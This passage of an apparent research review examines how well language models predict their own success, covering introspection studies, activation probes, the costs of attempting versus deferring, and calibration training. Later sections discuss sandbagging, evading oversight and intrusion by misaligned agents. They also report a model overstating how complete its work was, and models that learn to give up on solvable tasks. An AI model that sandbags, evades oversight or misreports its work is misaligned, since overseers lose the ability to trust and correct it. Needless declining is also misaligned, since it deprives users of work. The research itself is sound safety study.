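Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in capability alone can't explain the result. More training didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that differences in two models' training data or design can produce such an advantage without any introspection. Binder and colleagues' second experiment partly answers this objection. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4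 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, so that in a single pass a model works out that it would write "Fuji" and then finds the second character. This would explain why the method failed for longer answers. When asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the length of their own response, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. An agent can't work out a whole software repair in one pass, so self-simulation is unlikely to help it forecast how many tokens or how much time the repair will take. The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted whether they would give in to a user's doubts. Llama was right about itself in 74.5 percent of cases,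 and GPT-4o was right about Llama in 76.5 percent.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training on four newer open models and checked whether it also improved the models' descriptions of their general behaviour.

| Model | Accuracy at predicting single answers | Correlation of self-reports with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% → 74% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34% → 70% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
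| Gemma-4-31B | 53% → 65% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62% → 71% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models learned to predict single answers, but this hardly helped them describe how they usually behave. The researchers hypothesize that one answer leaves traces in the activations that produce it, so training only has to connect those traces to a report. They suggest that how often a model does something across many situations doesn't appear in any single computation. If this is right, an agent would for the same reason find it hard to report how many tokens it typically uses on a repair.

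In another experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict their habit of agreeing, meaning how much more readily they endorse a statement when endorsing it requires a "yes" rather than a "no". On new topics, the correlation between Llama's predictions and its actual habit rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed the habit. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions matched its behaviour before the training (a correlation of 0.95) better than its behaviour after it (0.85). Blandfort and Pawar describe Llama as the main example of this problem, but by their figures its predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old (0.93 against 0.74).

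This training improved self-reports about demographic bias in all four models but did not consistently improve predictions of exam accuracy. A developer who wanted a model to forecast its token use accurately would probably have to train it on records of that use, then measure its token use again in case the training had changed it.

### Questions that a model expects to fail

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) gave 15 models simpler tests of self-prediction. In one, a model ranked four exam questions by how hard they would be for it. The true ranking put questions the model answered correctly before those it got wrong, and ordered the questions within each group by the number of tokens it used. The larger models put about 70 percent of pairs in the right order and the smaller ones about 60 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. Reasoning models did no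 better than others (68.3 against 68.7 percent), although they answered more of the questions correctly.

These scores don't show self-knowledge, because a model could rank the questions by how hard they are for anyone. The benchmark includes no predictions by other models to rule this out.

In another test, models predicted which words would appear in their own list of associations with a target word. The best, o4-mini, was right 63 percent of the time. The models predicted that far too many of the words would appear. Most did not, so always answering "no" would have scored above 50 percent. The models also predicted their own refusals poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted whether it would answer a request only 32 percent of the time, and most models erred by predicting refusals for requests they then answered.

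The researchers also asked each model to write a multiple-choice question that it would probably get wrong, along with the correct answer. Nearly all the models wrote questions they could answer. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant because it expected to have trouble with the digits. Both models then answered their own questions correctly.

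The Llama example is a striking misjudgement, but the task is close to contradictory, because a model that must supply the correct answer will naturally choose a question it can answer. Ezra and colleagues point out that a model could get around this, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for digits of the factors, which it has while writing the question but couldn't easily recover later. None of the models did anything like this, which may reflect a lack of ingenuity as much as a lack of self-knowledge.

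### Predicting correctness from activations

A model's activations may contain information about its limits that doesn't appear in its answers, and linear probes can reveal it. A linear probe is only a weighted sum of activations, so it can't do much computation of its own. If it predicts those limits well, the information must already be present in the activations in an accessible form.

To build their probe, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues averaged a model's activations over the trivia questions it later answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages. The probe scores a new question by how far the model's activations lie in that direction. They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a predictor that used only the question's text. They trained the probe and the text predictor only on trivia. The table gives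 the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Questions | Text predictor | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Countries of cities | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

On factual questions, the probe was clearly better than the model's stated confidence. On school mathematics problems, the probe did no better than chance, perhaps because success there depends on a chain of steps the model has not yet begun. Software repairs take many more steps. On simple arithmetic, Llama's stated confidence did better than the probe.

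The researchers take the probe's success on new topics as evidence that the activations contain information about the model's own competence. But on trivia, the text predictor beat the probe for the five other models they tested. A stricter control would use the activations of a different language model, which could contain information about how hard a question is but not about the model answering it.

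*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes to predict whether one model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. Over all the questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The researchers suspected that this was because the models succeeded or failed together on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematics questions, so a signal about one model also helped predict another's results.

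When the comparison was limited to questions that only one of the two models got right, the model's own activations did better on factual questions in every comparison, by about 5 percent. This makes sense if models remember different facts and their activations reflect whether they have found one. On mathematics, the model's own activations still had no advantage.

The factual result is evidence of self-specific information, but it is a poor measure of how useful that information is. It exaggerates the gap because, on questions where the two models disagree, any signal that the other model will succeed leads to the wrong prediction. The advantage nearly vanished on ordinary questions, where nobody knows in advance which models will disagree.

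A model's text may also be enough to predict whether its answer will be correct, without access to its activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined answers that had not stated a conclusion in their first 48 tokens. A probe on the activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple features of the text. Across questions, however, predictions from the activations were no better than those of a language model trained to read the same text. The activations still contained a signal when the researchers compared two answers to the same question, where how hard the question is can't explain the difference.

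### Predicting the length of a response

*How Much is Left?* uses linear probes to predict how many tokens are left in a response. One probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt and predicts the total length. Another reads them at every token and predicts how many tokens remain. The paper compares the probes with always guessing the typical length for that set of questions. The table gives the average error, in tokens, of predictions made at the end of the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B.

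| Task | Constant guess | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 150 | 5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 59 | 42 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 166 | 115 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | 204 | 117 |

The probe had a smaller error than the constant guess for every model and task tested. On GSM8K, the prompt's length and wording alone were enough to get about half of this advantage. Part of the probe's remaining error was unavoidable, because the length of the model's answers to the same question varied by about 35 tokens between attempts.

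The second probe's estimate of the remaining length can rise as well as fall during a response. At 55 places where Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" while solving a GSM8K problem, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens, while it fell by 0.7 at comparable places elsewhere. "Wait" often means that a model is about to reconsider, so the model may have detected a mistake and revised its estimate of the work left, or the probe may have learned only that "Wait" tends to come before more text. The comparison didn't include other words that signal a longer answer, so it can't show which explanation is right.

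These results also cover only single, fairly short responses. The researchers excluded every response that reached 1,024 tokens, which removed about a third of the responses on the dataset with the longest reasoning. Unlike an agent, the model received no tool results partway through a response.

### Why a decodable signal may go unused

A probe has an advantage over the model because researchers fit it to many examples with the right answers, while ordinary training may never teach the model to turn the same activations into a statement. In one study, for example, probes could estimate the length of a response from activations, but in another, the models trained by Binder and colleagues couldn't predict it better than by always giving the most common answer. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

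Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed the open model OLMo 3 32B nine sentences, altered its activations while it processed one of them, and asked it which sentence that was. They compared the model's answers with those of a probe on the same trials, and repeated the test on copies of the model saved at different points in training.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
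|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, a probe could read the information almost perfectly, but the model couldn't report it at all. Even before training, when the weights were random, the probe was right 37 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. A network's structure alone can therefore carry forward a signal that serves no purpose in the model.

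The finished model's ability to report the change also depended on the layer where it was made. When a change of the same strength was made at a later layer, the model answered correctly only 37.7 percent of the time. The changes were artificial and large, four times the size of a typical activation, so the results may not apply to the fainter signals that arise during normal work.

Models can fail to use information in their activations that would improve their answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained probes to identify the correct option from a model's activations, and the probes picked it more often than the model did. A second set of probes predicted which option the model would choose, often with over 90 percent accuracy.

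There are hints that models use some of these signals. In experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, some models occasionally answered "I don't know" even though the prompt pushed them to answer. The probe scored these questions lower than the ones the models answered wrongly. The signal may have led the models to decline, but something else, such as an unfamiliar name in the question, could have caused both the low scores and the "I don't know" answers.

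Changing the signal is a better test of whether the model uses it than observing it. *How Much is Left?* shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the probe's direction as the model wrote. The average response length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the shift, compared with 227 without one. The paper didn't test shifts in random directions, which might also have changed the length, or measure whether the answers stayed correct. Even if the direction controls length, the model may not use it when estimating how much it will write. Researchers could test this by shifting the signal and checking whether the model's estimate changes, or by removing the signal and checking whether the estimate gets worse.

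## How a self-estimate becomes a decision to attempt, stop or ask for help

A model that can tell when it is likely to fail can hand the task to a person or another system before it makes a mistake. This is the main safety argument for accurate self-estimates, and it matters most for agents, whose mistakes can corrupt a database or break working software. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that a model that attempts every task leaves its user to check the results, and the user may miss an error. An accurate estimate prevents these harms only if the model acts on it, and the right action depends on how much harm a failure would do.

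### The break-even chance of success

Suppose that success is worth *r*, failure costs *c*, and declining a task costs nothing. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt earns on average

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

This is above zero only if

*p* > *c*/(*r* + *c*).

In the login repair, a correct fix might save the engineer two hours, while a wrong one might take six hours to clean up. The agent should attempt the repair only if its chance of success is above 6/(6 + 2), or 75 percent. If tests would catch a wrong fix within half an hour, the threshold falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 2), or 20 percent.

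Before writing any code, the agent in that example estimated a 72 percent chance of success. With the higher penalty for failure, that was low enough that it should have handed the repair over, which would have been right, since the repair failed. Partway through, its estimate had risen to 78 percent, high enough to justify continuing.

Handing over a task has a cost too, and so does the work still to be done. If these are *h* and *k*, the agent should continue only if

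*p* > (*c* + *k* − *h*)/(*r* + *c*).

If interrupting the engineer takes half an hour of their time and almost no work remains, the 75 percent threshold drops to 69 percent. The formula leaves out tokens already used because stopping won't recover them. As the work nears its end, *k* shrinks, so an agent needs less confidence to finish a task than to start it. BAGEN's stopping rule was far more lenient than this formula, since it ended a run only when the model predicted that success was impossible.

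### What a model earns by choosing its tasks

Over many tasks, the average profit per task offered is

*r* × *f* × TPR − *c* × (1 − *f*) × FPR.

Here *f* is the share of tasks that the model can do. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those tasks that it accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the remaining tasks that it accepts.

GPT-4.1's estimates for the short Python tasks in BigCodeBench show how much overconfidence can reduce a model's earnings. Suppose *r* = *c* = 1 and the model can do half the tasks. The break-even chance is 50 percent, and GPT-4.1's estimates are so high that it would accept every task, succeed at half of them and earn 0. With the threshold raised to 97 percent, it would earn about 0.1 per task. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would earn 0.5 per task.

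Correcting the overconfidence therefore recovers only about a fifth of the possible profit. GPT-4.1 can't recover the rest because it doesn't separate the tasks it can do from those it can't well enough. Even the 0.1 is slightly too high, since finding the best threshold requires knowing the results in advance.

A TPR of 60 percent and an FPR of 40 percent, for example, give a profit of 0.1. The table shows the profit at those same rates if the tasks were harder or easier, still with *r* = *c* = 1.

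| Share of tasks it can do | Accepts everything | Declines everything | Accepts 60% of doable and 40% of undoable tasks | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.80 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A model with weak discrimination does better by accepting everything if nearly all the tasks are doable, and by declining everything if hardly any are. A different threshold would change the figures in the fourth column but not this pattern. In the tests that produced the GPT-4.1 figures, Llama, GPT and Claude models beat a model with no self-knowledge only when the share of doable tasks was in a fairly narrow middle range.

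### Learning from failed contracts

In those calculations, the researchers made the decisions by applying a threshold to each model's estimates. Barkan and colleagues also let the models decide. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task, paying $1 for correct code and charging $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code passed. The whole exchange stayed in its context, and the researchers instructed it to treat an accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence.

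The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They adjusted the lists for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Each sequence had nine contracts, each either doable or not, and each model went through all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences. Half of the contracts were doable, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average.

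The choice was probably easier than in ordinary work, because a task that all models solve or all models fail is likely to look easy or hard. It also didn't require self-knowledge in the strict sense, since a model could have chosen perfectly just by knowing which tasks are difficult for language models in general.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profit rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing throughout. GPT-4.1 became only slightly better at telling which tasks it could do, as measured by AUROC, and Sonnet 3.5 did not improve at all. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, though their AUROC rose only slightly. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the extra profit came mainly from accepting fewer contracts.

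However, a model can't make a profit in this experiment just by declining more contracts. If it declined half of them at random, its true and false positive rates would be equal and its expected profit would still be 0. Sonnet 3.5 must have had some ability to rank the tasks from the start, but it accepted too many of them to earn much from that ability until experience of failure made it more selective.

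More capable models tended to learn more from this experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even by the ninth contract, all of the models still predicted success on more than half of the contracts, although they could not do half of the tasks.

The feedback was also one-sided, as it often is in real work, because a model received results only for the contracts it accepted. Failures can therefore correct overconfidence, but a model that has become too cautious gets no evidence that it could have done the tasks it declined.

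### Whether decisions follow the estimates

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models base their decisions on the probability estimates they state. They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had made so far, then looked in each group for a threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Nearly all decisions fitted such a threshold. They describe the models as approximately rational given their estimates, with bad decisions coming mostly from inflated estimates.

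The thresholds also show how the models weighed losses against gains. With equal stakes, a model should accept any contract with an estimated chance of success above 50 percent if the goal is to maximize average profit. A model that accepts only above 80 percent acts as if losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one, because 0.8/0.2 = 4. All the models were risk-averse in this sense. This partly offset their overconfidence, since a threshold of 80 percent is about right for a model whose estimates are 30 points too high. It also explains why a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's estimates led to a large drop in the number of contracts it accepted.

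The evidence for rationality is weaker than it looks because the model wrote its estimate and then its decision in the same short response, so it may have just kept the decision consistent with the estimate. A low threshold would also fit almost any model that accepts nearly everything, as GPT-4.1 did.

The researchers' second test was whether the models' choices fit a utility function that always rises with wealth. They derived the function *u* from the thresholds, using the fact that a model at its threshold *p* is indifferent between accepting and declining:

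*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *w* is the money made so far. Rearranged, this becomes

*p* × [*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*)] = (1 − *p*) × [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)].

For any thresholds between 0 and 1, if one extra dollar raises utility, every other extra dollar must too, so no such set of thresholds could have failed this test.

As in the earlier experiment on these tasks, the models had no reasoning budget, so the experiment shows how models choose when they must answer immediately. A model that can reason before it decides might notice that it has failed three of its last five contracts and correct its estimate, which would also be rational.

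### Tests that reward guessing

Sonnet 3.5 became cautious because failures cost it money. On most tests that developers use to compare models, a wrong answer carries no penalty. With *c* = 0, the break-even chance is also 0, so a model should answer every question, however unlikely it is to be right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models still make up facts, even after developers have trained them not to, because benchmarks reward guessing. They checked ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If one admits that it doesn't know the rest, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right, the first scores 60 and the second scores 70 under right-or-wrong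 grading.

| Scoring | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 70 |
| One point off for each wrong answer | 60 | 40 |

Their proposal is to state a confidence target *t* in each question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. This is the decision rule in reverse, because it sets the cost of failure so that the break-even chance is exactly *t*. A target of 50 percent gives a penalty of 1 point, and 90 percent gives 9. (For 75 percent, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

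Stating the target matters because the right amount of caution depends on it. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a bold model may be best under one penalty and a careful model under another, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. If the target is in the question, one model can do best at every target by adjusting how readily it answers. Testers can then check whether its error rate falls as the target rises, without asking it for a probability.

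The argument shows that the tests reward guessing, but not how much of models' guessing they cause. Other parts of training also encourage it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate responses during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Telling a model not to guess doesn't reliably stop it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

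A heavy penalty isn't right for every task. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, says models should never make up facts, but that trying something that might not work can be useful when they are coding a new feature. In the rule, *c* is small when tests will catch a failure and large when nobody checks the work.

### Training models to hold back

Developers can penalize wrong answers in training instead of in tests. The simplest way is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −*λ* for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*). According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), the TruthRL method uses *λ* = 1, which sets the threshold at 50 percent, and the Reinforced Hesitation method trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method trains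 a single model to follow different confidence targets, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained models to report how sure they are and left the decision for later. The model reasons about the question, then gives an answer and a confidence *q*. Its reward is

reward = *o* − (*o* − *q*)²,

where *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error makes honesty the best policy, as in Hathidara's training of agents. An honest model with a chance *p* of being right earns *p*² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

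This training made the models much better calibrated without reducing their accuracy, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of question. But on those questions the calibration error often remained high, and a model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

The reward needs its first term because a model that earns points only for accurate confidence can give an obviously wrong answer, state 0 percent confidence and get a perfect score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared 13 rewards and found this failure. The table shows four of these rewards.

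| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Correctness only | 44% | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Brier score only | 0.6% | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 66% | 0.07 | 0.62 |
| "Log-1", the most accurate | 72% | 0.06 | 0.67 |

When rewarded on the Brier score alone, the model became almost perfectly calibrated, but nearly all its answers were wrong. The combined rewards avoided this loss of accuracy and removed most of the calibration error, but the AUROC barely changed. As with Sonnet 3.5 and its contracts, the model learned how often it is right overall but little about which of its answers are right. Oddly, rewarding correctness alone led to lower accuracy than the combined rewards, so the training runs may differ in more than their rewards.

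### Models that learn to give up

Rewarding a model for declining can also go wrong in the other direction. Arora and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate value, *b*, for a safe fallback. Depending on the task, the fallback was declining to answer, undoing changes or passing the task to another model. In theory, the model should fall back whenever its chance of success is below *b*.

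The first test used a small neural network that moved through mazes. It could either solve the maze within 50 steps to reach a goal or take a clear passage to a safe square. Every maze had a solution. With *b* = 0.4, two standard training methods, GRPO and RLOO, soon produced a network that always went to the safe square. RLOO did the same at every value of *b* from 0.3 upwards. At 0.1, the network almost stopped using the safe square, and at 0.2 it solved some mazes but quickly stopped improving.

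The network stopped attempting the mazes because, early in training, it solved so few that the safe square gave more reward on average. It then no longer got the practice that would have made attempting them the better choice. Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal fades as one outcome approaches certainty, so the network can't easily recover.

Their remedy, GracefulRL, changes the quantity that training maximises to

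(1 − *b*) × log(chance of success) + *b* × log(chance of no error).

If the chance of success is scored by its logarithm, doubling it from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as doubling it from 40 to 80 percent, so a model that has almost stopped trying still gains a lot by trying more often.

The researchers also trained Qwen3 language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems or answer "I don't know". A sentence in the prompt set the level of caution, ranging from an instruction to always attempt an answer to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from the AIME competition, the error rate was 8.9 percent at the most cautious setting, compared with 79.1 percent after training that rewarded only success. The success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower.

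These figures show that the cautious model was still overconfident. Since 79.1 percent of the original answers were wrong, at most 20.9 percent were right. The cautious model therefore solved at most 17.8 percent of the problems, and at most two thirds of the answers it gave were right (17.8 out of 26.7). The most cautious setting used *b* = 0.8, which makes an answer worthwhile only if it is more than 80 percent likely to be right. By that standard, the model would have scored slightly better by never answering, with 0.80 points per problem instead of at most 0.76. A user who wants some problems solved would still prefer the trained model to one that never answers.

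In Minesweeper, where a wrong move can't be undone, GracefulRL raised the success rate and lowered the error rate. So learning when to hold back doesn't always reduce how often a model succeeds.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it either answered wrongly or declined. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported rates of 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran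 at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort.

These rates don't show how often a model is wrong overall, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess on. The company's main score for the test, the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and doesn't penalize declining, so it corresponds to *r* = *c* = 1. The table gives approximate results per 100 questions, with Opus's answers calculated from its index and guessing rate.

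| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

Opus would beat Carbon by seven points on a test without penalties, but would lose by six if each wrong answer lost a full point. The two would tie at a deduction of about 0.6 points, because Opus gives seven more right answers and twelve more wrong ones. Neither model is better for every use, as Kalai and colleagues argue.

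Argon guesses less than Carbon but scores lower, because it gets ten fewer questions right. A very weak model can also have a very low rate, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0. On another edition of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1 percent.

A high rate also doesn't prove that a model misjudges what it knows. The model may overestimate its chance of being right, or it may recognise that an answer is unlikely to be right and give it anyway. Asking the model to state a probability as well could distinguish these explanations.

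Guessing rates can change quickly between versions. Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate fell by 38 points for its successor. It then fell to 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Over a similar upgrade, OpenAI's rate rose from 50 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. These large changes suggest that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model, and that more capable models don't automatically guess less.

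Developers now have some incentive to reduce it. According to Sebastian Raschka's breakdown, the current Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking of models, gives 10 percent of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 percent to not guessing. For a model that gets 58 of 100 questions right, one more right answer adds about 0.10 points to the index. Giving one more wrong answer instead of declining subtracts about 0.12, because wrong answers are measured as a share of the 42 questions the model didn't answer correctly. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it is at least a little more likely to be right than wrong.

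### The cost of deferring too often

A model loses a success whenever it declines a task it could have done. The loss per task offered is *r* × *f* × (1 − TPR), and it is largest for a capable model, which can do most of the tasks it's offered. In the earlier table, a model that could do 90 percent of its tasks earned 0.80 by accepting everything and 0.50 by choosing for itself. By declining tasks, it avoided 0.06 in failures but gave up 0.36 in successes.

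A model may defer unnecessarily for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. For example, a model with context anxiety may abandon work that it had ample room to finish. Rewarding it for declining would make the problem worse. It would be more useful to correct its estimate of how much space is left in its context window.

Deferring also helps only if the recipient does the task better than the agent would. Another language model of similar ability often won't, because Ashuach and colleagues found that such models tend to fail on the same questions. A much stronger model or a person is a better choice, but each handover to a person takes up their time. If an agent asks for help with 30 of every 100 tasks and could have done 20 of those 30 itself, two-thirds of its requests are unnecessary, and the person may start approving them without looking closely.

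The experiments on contracts, mathematics and factual questions measure whether a model declines, which is simpler than handing over unfinished work. An agent that stops halfway through the login repair leaves changed files and untested ideas behind, and the engineer must work out what it did before she can continue. A full measurement would count her time as well as the failures avoided. It would also count the times an agent should have asked for help and didn't, such as when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was missing a tool it needed.

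## Whether better self-estimates also make models more dangerous

The case for accurate self-estimates assumes that the agent is trying to do what its user and developer want. An agent can also work towards a harmful goal, because someone is misusing it or because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent told to carry out a cyberattack. A failed action can lead to detection, so an agent that can predict which actions will fail has more potential for misuse.

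The general argument runs as follows.

1. Harmful projects, like honest ones, include attempts whose failure is costly or exposes the agent.
2. An agent that attempts only what it can do gets more of what it is after, whatever that is.
3. Accurate self-estimates therefore help a misused or misaligned agent as they help an honest one.

The formula for what a model earns by choosing its tasks supports this, because nothing in it depends on whether the tasks are legitimate.

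### Modelling the risk

Barkan, Black and Sourbut quantified the argument in 2025, before they published their experiments. Their main scenario was resource acquisition, in which an agent takes paid contracts and loses money when it fails. Money is useful for almost any goal, so the scenario applies to both harmless and harmful agents. They calculated how much self-knowledge would be worth to each of 15 Llama, GPT and Claude models, using the models' self-estimates and results on the short Python tasks in BigCodeBench.

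Self-knowledge was already somewhat useful, but only after a correction for overconfidence and only when the tasks were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. The researchers also considered sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on an evaluation. Overconfident models would tend to miss a target score by a noticeable margin. In a third scenario, self-knowledge also gave many models some advantage in evading oversight.

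To find out whether newer models are riskier, the researchers adjusted the mix of tasks so that every model could do the same share of them. Any remaining difference between models came from self-knowledge, not skill. In eight of the nine combinations of scenario and model family, newer and more capable models showed no increase in risk. The exception was a possible trend in the Claude family towards hitting a target score more accurately.

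Holding skill fixed isolates the effect of self-knowledge, but skill changes the most between model generations. A more skilled agent succeeds at more of the tasks it accepts, so it earns more even if its self-estimates are no more accurate. Overall risk can therefore rise even when self-knowledge stays the same.

In the later experiments, more capable Claude models were better at predicting their success on the same tasks, which is an exception to the flat trend. Several models also made better choices after a few failures, so an estimate made before the first attempt may understate how well an agent will choose later in a project. Barkan and colleagues still conclude that poor self-knowledge limits the current risk in scenarios like these, but they warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

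### When choosing attempts pays

Knowing one's limits is valuable only if failing at a task is worse than declining it. The table shows what an agent earns per task if it can do half of the tasks and each success is worth 1. Without self-knowledge, the agent can only accept or decline them all.

| Cost of each failure | Best result without self-knowledge | Result with perfect self-knowledge | Gain |
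|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A fraudster who sends thousands of messages is close to the top row, because an ignored message barely sets the fraud back. The fraud needs no self-knowledge, so poor self-estimates don't protect against it. An intruder in a closely watched network is near the bottom row, because one failed step can end the whole project. The argument applies mainly to projects like the intrusion.

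The gain also shrinks as an agent gets better at its tasks, because the agent has fewer failures to avoid. A very capable agent can do a lot of harm without knowing its limits.

Arithmetically, choosing well which tasks to attempt helps an agent whatever its goal, but honest and harmful agents have different alternatives when they decline a task. An honest agent that expects to fail can hand the task to a person or a stronger system, and the task may still get done. An agent working against its developer can't openly ask for help, so declining often means giving up the opportunity. A misused agent is in between, because the person misusing it can help.

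Overconfidence in a harmful agent also has the accidental benefit that failed attempts warn its overseers. But this safeguard is unreliable, because an overconfident agent makes more attempts, some of which will succeed, and even a failed attack can do damage.

### Python tasks and older models

A BigCodeBench task stays the same while the model works, and nobody is trying to stop the model. In a harmful project, success may depend on defences the agent can't see and on people who react to what it does. Barkan and colleagues considered the tasks reasonable for modelling paid work but much less suitable for modelling how a model might evade oversight. They recommend repeating the measurements on tasks that test dangerous abilities directly.

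Results from other kinds of task suggest the choice of task matters. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence, for example, was a good guide on simple arithmetic but a poor one on trivia. If self-knowledge varies that much between two kinds of short question, a score on Python functions is weak evidence of whether an agent could foresee the outcome of a fraud or an intrusion.

The models are also old. Even in the later experiments, the newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, several generations behind the strongest models of late 2026. The limited evidence on newer models suggests that they still judge their work poorly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that when the company's staff used the model for research, it often stated easily checked guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and repeated actions that weren't working.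 GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 performed close to chance when they reviewed finished coding work.

The next model may estimate its own limits more accurately. Hathidara's training made a small agent much better calibrated without lowering its success rate, and developers have good commercial reasons to try the same training on large agents.

### Ability and propensity

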